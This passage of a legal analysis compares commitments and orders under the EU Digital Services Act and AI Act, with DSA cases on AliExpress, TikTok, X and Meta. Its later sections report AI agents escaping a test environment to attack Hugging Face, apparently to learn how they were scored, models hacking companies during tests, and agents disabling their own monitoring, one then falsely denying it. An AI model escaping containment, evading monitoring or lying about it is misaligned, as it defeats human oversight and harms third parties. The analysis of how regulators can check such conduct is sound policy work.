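AliExpress, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, shows how the Commission can accept commitments on some concerns and continue with the rest. It opened proceedings in March 2024. In June 2025 it accepted a long list of commitments, set out in the European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025). They cover the following, among other things:

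- outside specialists to look for "hidden links", fake listings that sellers use to sell counterfeits and other illegal products
- stricter checks on sellers' identities and on food supplements
- automatic blurring of images of adult products
- a clearly labelled button for reporting illegal content, and a link for appeals
- a searchable public record of advertisements
- access to public data for researchers, including customised datasets on request.

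AliExpress's commitments last five years. An independent Monitoring Trustee receives regular reports from AliExpress and gives the Commission its own view in November 2025, after the first year, after the second year, and whenever it notices an anomaly. The schedule has no fixed dates for the last three years. A breach of the commitments counts as a breach of the Digital Services Act, so the Commission can fine AliExpress for it. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission probably cannot fine a company for breaching its commitments.

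On the same day, the Commission preliminarily found that AliExpress was not doing enough to assess and reduce the risk of illegal products on its site. This part of the case ended on 20 July 2026, when the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million and ordered it to act (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). AliExpress had to submit an action plan by 20 October. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), a board of national regulators then has a month to give its opinion and the Commission another month to decide, so a decision is due by about 20 December.

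AliExpress objected that the fine was disproportionate and did not reflect the "proactive enhancements" it had made. Lewis Silkin reports that the company planned to appeal, partly because the Commission had not given it enough credit for its voluntary commitments. The objection resembles Google's fallback argument in the Shopping case, except that the Commission had accepted AliExpress's commitments. If a court heard the objection, it would have to decide how much a partial settlement should reduce a fine for the rest of the case, but not whether the Commission should have settled the whole case.

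Fortune (2026) reports that the fine on AliExpress was for conduct until at least June 2025, when the Commission accepted the company's commitments. Later improvements cannot undo a breach before that date, though they might still be a reason for leniency. But ACM, the Dutch regulator, said that AliExpress had taken no appropriate measures between the preliminary findings and the fine.

### TikTok and X on the same day

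On 5 December 2025, the Commission closed two cases involving advertising transparency. It accepted commitments from TikTok and fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million.

TikTok's case concerned its advertising repository, a public database that the law requires so that outsiders can find scams and influence campaigns. In May 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that the repository did not meet the law's requirements. *European Commission preliminarily findings* (Lacourt, 2025) reports that officials had studied internal documents, tested TikTok's tools and interviewed experts. TikTok then committed to improve the repository within two to twelve months, depending on the measure, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. MLex's *TikTok’s commitments under DSA published in EU’s Official Journal*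 (2026) reports that the commitments bind TikTok for five years.

The Commission had already done most of the work by May, so Kokott's point in Alrosa that commitments save the regulator work explains little here. By accepting commitments, the Commission gained a quick improvement and avoided a dispute over a finding.

The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur (2025) lists the three breaches the Commission found: misleading design, poor advertising transparency and inadequate access to data for researchers. The decision, *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (European Commission, 2025), rests on Article 73, which covers findings and orders, and Article 74, which covers fines.

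In Agence Europe's *European Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on transparency of its advertising repository*, a senior EU official said that the main goal was "not to impose fines at all costs but to see platforms comply". The remark suggests that how a case is resolved can depend on the company's willingness to comply.

A regulator can sensibly consider such willingness, because it helps predict whether a company will keep its word. But it is separate from whether the company's offer would work as well as an order. Suppose a platform fights the Commission for two years and then sends a detailed offer with outside testers and a trustee. Under the necessity test, the Commission would have to consider whether the offer would work as well as an order, and the two years of fighting would matter only as evidence of the platform's reliability. If the Commission refused the offer simply because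 the platform had been difficult, it would struggle to defend the refusal as proportionate, unless it also wanted a finding or a fine to deter others.

### A plan after the finding

Commitments and orders led to more similar results than the announcements suggested. After a finding on systemic-risk duties, the platform must draft an action plan for the Commission to approve. The EU accepted X's plan for fixing its breaches on 15 July 2026, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). In October it approved the plan of the shopping platform Temu, which the Commission had also fined, according to Kommersant's *ЕС одобрил план Temu по устранению нарушений Закона о цифровых услугах* (2026).

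X, like TikTok, proposed its own measures and waited for the Commission to approve them. A company can therefore write the terms without offering commitments, which removes one of their supposed advantages. X also received a non-compliance finding and a €120 million fine, which the Commission can defend, as in competition law, by pointing to aims beyond fixing X's service.

### Meta and the decisions of late 2026

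The newest commitments are Meta's, which the Commission made binding on 30 November 2026, to improve how people report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram. Users will reach the reporting tool within two clicks instead of the 11 to 20 it took before, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). They will choose from common categories such as fraud instead of writing a legal explanation, and Meta will remove prompts urging them to consult a lawyer first. Users who appeal a decision about their posts will be able to explain why and attach up to three files. Meta has four months to make the changes, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Commission also closed two other parts of the proceedings because it no longer had grounds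 to continue them.

Three days later, the European Commission addressed another part of the case in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). It accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements, which had appeared on screens in the EU billions of times. Among other complaints, it said that users lacked adequate tools for reporting these advertisements. The new commitments on reporting illegal content evidently did not settle that complaint. Meta can still respond, but if the Commission confirms its view, it could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

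The table shows how long each case took from opening to decision.

| Case | Opened | Decided | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite rewards | April 2024 | August 2024 | 105 days | Commitments with no end date |
| AliExpress, commitments | March 2024 | June 2025 | 15 months | Commitments for five years |
| TikTok advertising repository | February 2024 | December 2025 | 21 months | Commitments for five years |
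| X | December 2023 | December 2025 | 24 months | Finding, order and €120 million fine |
| AliExpress, illegal products | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 months | Finding, order and €550 million fine |
| Meta reporting tools | April 2024 | November 2026 | 31 months | Commitments, four months to implement |

Commitments did not reliably save time, and Meta's took longer than either fine. The Commission reached the two quickest settlements without first issuing preliminary findings on the same points, which suggests that the time saving comes from offering commitments early. A provider that waits for the AI Office to finish its evaluation loses much of that advantage, although it may not know what to offer before then.

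### What the Commission seems to prefer

Most of the commitments concern things an outsider can check, such as a button, a label, a database or the removal of a programme. The Commission has been less willing to accept commitments on the broader question of whether a platform assesses and reduces its risks well enough. It fined AliExpress over that, and it is now pursuing Meta over it. Lewis Silkin notes that the Commission treats failures of this kind as particularly serious. There are exceptions to this pattern. AliExpress's commitments include some measures against risk, and X was fined partly over a database much like TikTok's. With so few cases, the pattern may also partly reflect which companies chose to offer commitments.

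If the pattern holds, the Commission is less likely to accept a commitment from the provider with the filter. Whether a filter stops enough attacks is a question about reducing risk, so the Commission might prefer to issue an order. The provider could improve its chances by promising things that officials can check, such as a published testing schedule, a maximum success rate for outside attackers and a trustee who reports any increase in that rate.

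These choices do not show that the Commission had to make them. When it accepted TikTok's repository commitments, it did not say that a fine would have been unlawful, and a practice of settling does not by itself give companies a right to settle. The practice might help a company that was treated differently without good reason, since equal treatment is also a principle of EU law. To establish that the Commission has a duty to accept adequate commitments, a platform would need a court to annul a finding or an order because the Commission had rejected such an offer.

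### Users and researchers without a finding

Article 54 of the Digital Services Act lets users claim compensation for losses caused by a breach. Someone who lost money through a defective product on AliExpress can cite the Commission's finding of July 2026, at least as evidence. Someone harmed by a practice covered only by the commitments of June 2025 has to prove the breach without such a finding, because the Commission never decided whether that practice breached the Act. Critics of Alrosa made a similar complaint about competition cases.

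Commitments can still influence other companies. Margrethe Vestager, then a Commission vice-president, said that the TikTok Lite decision "sends a clear message to the entire social media industry". In European Interest's *AliExpress Commits to Address EU’s Security Concerns*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, describes the AliExpress decision as an illustration of what the Commission expects. Chapman (2025), in *Lessons From AliExpress’ Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*, called those commitments "precedent-setting" and expected them to make AliExpress comply with the law in six areas, including researchers' access to data.

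For researchers, a settlement can be more useful than a finding alone, because it specifies what they will get, such as customised datasets on request. But these promises bind only AliExpress and last five years. Another marketplace could refuse to provide customised datasets and argue that the law does not require them. TikTok's rivals could likewise dispute the Commission's view of reward programmes, since no court has had to rule on it in the TikTok Lite case.

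Other criticism concerns enforcement. Digital Watch's *AliExpress agrees to binding EU rules on data and transparency* points to undefined terms such as "public data" and reports experts' doubts about internal monitoring that lacks measurable benchmarks or outside checks. The Monitoring Trustee partly addresses these doubts, but a trustee also needs benchmarks, and "robust" screening of sellers is hard to measure. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, does not seem to object to settlements in principle. It welcomed both TikTok's commitments and the decision against X in *DSA enforcement decision against X and TikTok commitments good news for consumers* (2025). Its response to the AliExpress settlement, *Consumers welcome Commission action on AliExpress* (2025), stressed that the Commission now had to check whether the company kept its commitments.

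## OpenAI's 2026 incidents: applying the argument to a live AI risk

The AI Act has not yet produced a commitment or an order on a model, but OpenAI's incidents of 2026 could lead to the first. In July the company disclosed that AI agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) called it the first documented case of an agent escaping a test and attacking another company's working systems. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

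On 30 July Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. Foo (2026) reported that, according to EU officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them.

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two further cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

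### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, did not say which companies had received the requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

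The Commission's tone hardened in September. A spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order", and added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

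In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*) about loss of control and how far people can still monitor new models. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

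As of 6 December 2026, the Commission has announced no evaluation under Article 92 and no structured dialogue, binding commitment or order under Article 93. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

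Opening formal proceedings, which serve to prepare a fine, would not by itself bring an order or a commitment closer. But it could make a later commitment more useful, because the Commission could reopen the proceedings if OpenAI broke that commitment. If OpenAI wants the Commission to trust its commitment, it is better off offering it after proceedings have started.

OpenAI could also argue, before proportionality is considered, that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research activities and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the case told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Lawyers have doubted this. OpenAI could also contest a fine for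 the July attack because it took place before the Commission had any enforcement powers. An order would avoid the dispute over timing because it concerns the risk a model poses now.

If the exemption does cover internal testing, commitments become more attractive to the Commission, since OpenAI could agree to rules for its test environments that nobody could order it to adopt. The Court of Justice accepted in Alrosa that a company may concede more than the Commission could impose. The Commission would then accept the commitment because it had no power to issue the order, and the argument from proportionality would be irrelevant.

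### Have AI companies kept their voluntary promises?

The argument for commitments depends on the company doing what it offered as reliably as if the regulator had ordered it. Two sets of public promises give some evidence about this.

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on subjects such as safety testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these into 30 indicators and checked each of the 16 companies that had signed. A company scored one point on an indicator if its own published documents showed it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

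Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, the files that make up a trained model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed by the end of 2024, which may be less than what they did. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it in public, and most of the promises did not require publication. A high score can also overstate a company's performance, because some promises were so loose that almost any activity would satisfy them. One indicator, for example, is "Advance AI safety research". The European carmakers had promised a specific number, so everyone could see that they had missed it.

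At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 20 companies made promises with more demanding terms. They would set thresholds for intolerable risk, publish frameworks explaining how they would stay below them, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not. Publishing a framework is about the easiest of these promises to keep and to check, but eight of the 20 companies had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

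*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The low scores partly reflect a strict standard. The authors work at SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for better risk management, and they compare a young industry with ones that have had decades of practice. They also scored the companies' documents, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents. Their observations about wording matter more here than the totals. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how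 much risk they would accept. Some weakened their frameworks in later versions without clearly explaining why.

A regulator can conclude fairly firmly from these studies that many voluntary promises are too vague for anyone to say whether the company kept them, and that the company can rewrite them. But the studies are about an industry, and the Commission would be dealing only with OpenAI, which has the best score in the White House study. The studies also do not cover binding commitments, where a regulator has negotiated the wording and can act on a breach. OpenAI could fairly say that its record on vague promises in 2023 does not predict how it would treat a precise, enforceable one.

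### Who checks

A company's own account can mislead a regulator even when the company is relatively careful. Anthropic had the highest score in the study of frameworks. But in November 2026 METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in August and concluded that it understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A regulator could want someone else to check such reports even if the mistake was unintentional.

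The same episode shows a limit of outside checking. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but it is a poor reason to withhold it from the AI Office.

By then both companies had begun to give outside assessors access. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) recounts that Anthropic withheld one model from the UK's AI Security Institute before its release and a few days later committed to embedded third-party evaluators. In October it gave six METR staff access like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under OpenAI's *Our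 first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), they work within an agreed scope and publish independently, while OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements are voluntary, and nothing in EU law stops either company from ending them. They could become part of a binding commitment, but the assessors would then have to report to the AI Office without redactions, and OpenAI would have to give up the power to narrow the scope of their work or dismiss them. The trustee who monitors AliExpress already works on roughly these terms.

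The AI Office would struggle to do the job alone. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In July Stan put the evaluation unit's staff at 36. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. If each team had six people, like METR's at Anthropic, covering five companies would take 30 people, most of the unit.

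So the Commission will probably depend on outsiders to check whether a measure works, whether it chooses an order or a commitment. An order can require outside testing as easily as a commitment can. Companies therefore can't claim such testing as an advantage of commitments, nor can a regulator object that commitments are harder to verify.

### A hypothetical case

The case that follows is hypothetical, and the figures in it are invented. The AI Office evaluates a model that OpenAI already sells in the EU, so the research exemption does not apply. During the evaluation, agents running on the model sometimes try to leave the environment meant to confine them, and OpenAI's monitoring misses one attempt in ten. The evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The Office wants the following within 45 days:

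- monitoring that catches at least 99 attempts in 100
- monthly tests by outsiders, who devise new attempts each time
- a report to the Office within 24 hours of any real escape.

OpenAI might publish these terms as company policy, which would be a voluntary promise, or offer them in a structured dialogue as a binding commitment. If it offered nothing, the Commission would draft an order in the same words. The argument from proportionality has the same premises in each case: an order must be necessary, the offer must burden OpenAI less than an order would, and the offer must work equally well.

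### If OpenAI makes a voluntary promise

The promise is plainly less burdensome than an order, so OpenAI's case depends on whether it would work equally well. OpenAI could point to its score in the White House study, the precision of the promise's terms, and the assessors already in its offices. The Commission could answer that OpenAI can change its policy at any time, and that OpenAI's own agents have twice weakened the company's monitoring, which the promise relies on.

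When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability, according to Martino Lena. A regulator asked to rely on that promise would first need to know how to measure monitorability, where the limit is and what happens if the next model crosses it. Lena also notes from the same document that when Astra refused a dangerous request in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success for the model, on the assumption that it could have done the task. That choice is defensible and cautious, but a different one would have produced different scores. In the hypothetical case, someone has to decide what counts as an attempted escape, and a 99% success rate means little if the company can decide that afterwards.

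A court would almost certainly uphold the order. It would ask only whether the Commission had made a manifest error in thinking an unenforceable promise less reliable, and the studies alone would probably be enough to support that judgment. OpenAI's best reply, drawn from Bordessa, is that the Commission could make the promise binding. But Article 93 lets the Commission do so only if OpenAI offers a commitment in a dialogue, and under Alrosa the Commission does not have to suggest improvements to an offer.

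As with the filter, OpenAI would do better to install the monitoring than to promise it. Once the monitoring was in place, the Office's finding that OpenAI misses one attempt in ten would be out of date.

### If OpenAI offers a binding commitment

The argument is most likely to hold for the binding commitment. OpenAI's engineers would do the same work on the same schedule under either the commitment or the order, and the same outsiders would test the result. The main difference in burden is the fine for defying an order. A commitment probably carries no such fine, which makes it less burdensome but also less reliable.

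How much less reliable the commitment is depends on how long the Commission would need to respond. Suppose the outside testers report on 1 May that the monitoring now catches only 80 attempts in 100. Under the order, the Commission could begin fining proceedings that week. If it had accepted the commitment instead, it could do so only by alleging that OpenAI had infringed Article 55. Otherwise it would first have to order the measures, which means giving OpenAI at least ten working days to be heard and then some time to comply. If it allowed two weeks for compliance, it could start proceedings for defying the order in early June, about a month later than if it had ordered the measures at the outset.

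A month's delay matters when agents might be attacking a hospital. But fining proceedings do not repair a monitor either, and because OpenAI has a right to respond first, a fine would also arrive long after the failure. The order's advantage is that OpenAI knows in April how much it could be fined for a failure in May. A court would have to judge how much that knowledge changes OpenAI's behaviour, given that the company already faces possible fines under Article 55 and considerable public attention.

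OpenAI could narrow the gap by agreeing that its agent features switch off in the EU whenever the monthly score falls below 99 and stay off until the testers are satisfied. This would stop the danger faster than any fine, but it would also make the commitment more burdensome than an order without such a clause. OpenAI may still prefer the commitment, but a company's preferences count for little under the necessity test, unlike the owner's preferences under the statute in the Berlin chestnut tree case.

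In court, OpenAI would have to show that it made the offer before the order, that the offer covered every concern the evaluation confirmed, and that it would work as well as the order. It would need test results to show the last of these, and the embedded assessors might supply them. If METR or Apollo had reported that the new monitoring caught 99 attempts in 100, the Commission could not leave the report out, because the judges in Tetra Laval required evidence to be complete as well as accurate. If the assessors had reported 93, OpenAI would lose because its offer would not work as well as the order.

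The Commission would have to show a completed evaluation and a serious, substantiated concern, and give exact grounds for the order. It would not have to prove that the commitment was bound to fail. Judges would check the facts and reasoning in some depth but defer to the Commission on the technical judgment. Its decision would probably survive if it explained that it could not fine a breach of the commitment and that the provider's monitoring had already failed twice. The decision might not survive if it never mentioned the offer, since OpenAI, unlike Alrosa, would be the company under investigation.

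The Commission may also have a reason to refuse commitments that is unrelated to reliability. If it is already preparing proceedings, as Bloomberg reported, it will want to keep the option of fining OpenAI for past conduct, and a declaration that no grounds for action remain might rule that out. OpenAI could weaken this objection by agreeing in its offer that the declaration covers only future mitigation, if Article 93 permits that.

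### If OpenAI offers nothing

If OpenAI has offered no commitment, there is nothing to compare with the order, so the argument does not apply. Under the ruling on Italian trailers, the Commission does not have to imagine a commitment that was never offered. OpenAI could not later object in court that it would willingly have promised the same thing.

OpenAI could still challenge the order's content. The Commission has to choose the least burdensome order that reaches its chosen level of protection, and OpenAI might argue that 95 attempts in 100 would be enough, or that quarterly tests would do. The first objection would probably fail because the Commission may set the level of protection. The second is stronger because it disputes only how to reach that level. If models change little between April and June, monthly tests may add cost without adding safety, and the Commission should be able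 to explain why it wants them.

OpenAI would also get a hearing before the order, which would give it a last chance to offer commitments. An offer made on the ninth of ten working days, by a company that had months to make one, would carry little weight unless the Commission could delay the order. The Commission would still be wise to answer the offer in a paragraph.

### Speed, later changes and other providers

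The table compares the three instruments when their terms are the same.

| | Voluntary promise | Binding commitment | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate | As soon as both sides agree on a text | After a hearing, unless the matter is too urgent |
| Verification | Assessors whom OpenAI admits, on its terms | Outsiders who report to the AI Office | Outsiders who report to the AI Office |
| After a breach | Bad publicity or a new order | A new order, or a fine for infringing Article 55 | A fine for defying the order |
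| Changing the terms | OpenAI can do it alone | Through a revision clause, if there is one | The Commission amends the order or issues another |
| Other providers | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound |

A commitment would not necessarily be quicker than an order, as the Digital Services Act cases showed, although the Commission could save time under the AI Act by not holding a public consultation. The time needed would depend largely on whether OpenAI sent a finished text with test results or an invitation to talk. The safety unit has only about 40 people, so a finished text would save the Office substantial work.

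Commitments have a stronger advantage when the model changes. The Office must base an order for mitigation on an evaluation, and it will have evaluated one model. By the time the order takes effect, OpenAI may have released another, and it would be entitled to ask whether the old evaluation justifies measures for the new model. In a commitment, OpenAI could agree that the terms cover every agent model it sells in the EU for the next three years. A company that gives up that objection deserves some credit when the Commission compares the two instruments, and the commitment might then protect the public better than the order.

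The freedom to adapt must not let OpenAI weaken its safeguards, or it defeats the purpose of the commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders cannot tell a sensible update from a retreat unless the company publishes what it changed and why. A revision clause could let OpenAI replace a monitoring method if outside testers confirmed that the new one scored at least as well, and require the Commission's consent for any other change.

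A commitment or an order would bind only OpenAI. This matters less for escaping agents than for malicious software, where hackers can switch providers. Better monitoring at OpenAI reduces the risk from its own escaping agents, whatever its competitors do. But the Commission is also questioning Anthropic about similar incidents. If it accepted a commitment from one company and issued an order to the other, equal treatment would require a reason, such as a weaker offer from the company that received the order.

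In an emergency, a voluntary promise may be the most useful of the three options, as it was when TikTok suspended its rewards programme within days. If OpenAI paused the agent features during talks, the Commission would lose its strongest reason for refusing to negotiate. If OpenAI kept them running, the Commission could order a restriction first and examine the offer afterwards. The Commission might have to rely on a shortened hearing to do this, because its power to impose interim measures on model providers may not survive a legal challenge.

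### Cooperation or the full range of powers

AI companies can make a reasonable case for settling these matters by agreement. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents early. Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026) reported that in May OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its new model on its own initiative. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before August as "very cooperative". The Office needs companies to tell it about internal failures it could not find itself, and a company that expects an order after every disclosure may disclose less, or have its lawyers write the disclosures. The engineers who built the monitoring also know better than officials which change would work.

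Some of this goodwill was less voluntary than it looks, because Article 55 already requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Cooperation also varied between companies, which makes it hard to base a policy on. By the date of OpenAI's offer, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without discussing access to its models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that EU regulators depended on whatever companies chose to volunteer. The Commission replied that once its powers began in August, it would make sure to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model "if needed", as IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported. By the time Virkkunen answered her parliamentary question, Anthropic had offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The record does not prove that the approaching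 powers led to this offer, though they are unlikely to have discouraged it.

An open letter to EU leaders in November took the opposite view of what should come next. Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote it with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, whose newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for AI safety, they want the Commission to follow its information requests with the full range of escalating measures, from evaluations to fines and the removal of models from the market. They argue that the risk changed sharply in 2026, when new models acquired dangerous hacking abilities and escaped systems attacked European targets. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission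 also called for mandatory tests of the most advanced models in September.

Proportionality does not prevent the Commission from taking the first step, an evaluation, which it needs before it can order mitigation of a systemic risk. The letter's supporters and the companies also need the evaluation, though for opposite reasons. OpenAI cannot show that an offer meets the Commission's concerns until it knows what they are. Proportionality begins to limit the Commission when it considers the more severe step of removing models from the market, as Regnier concedes in saying that this would happen "in extreme cases and where necessary".

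The letter's other main demand, that the EU build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power, may matter more to the argument about commitments. The letter objects that the Act's heaviest duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. If the Commission could verify such claims, it could more easily catch a provider breaking an order. It would also find it harder to refuse a good commitment on the ground that nobody could tell whether the provider was keeping it.
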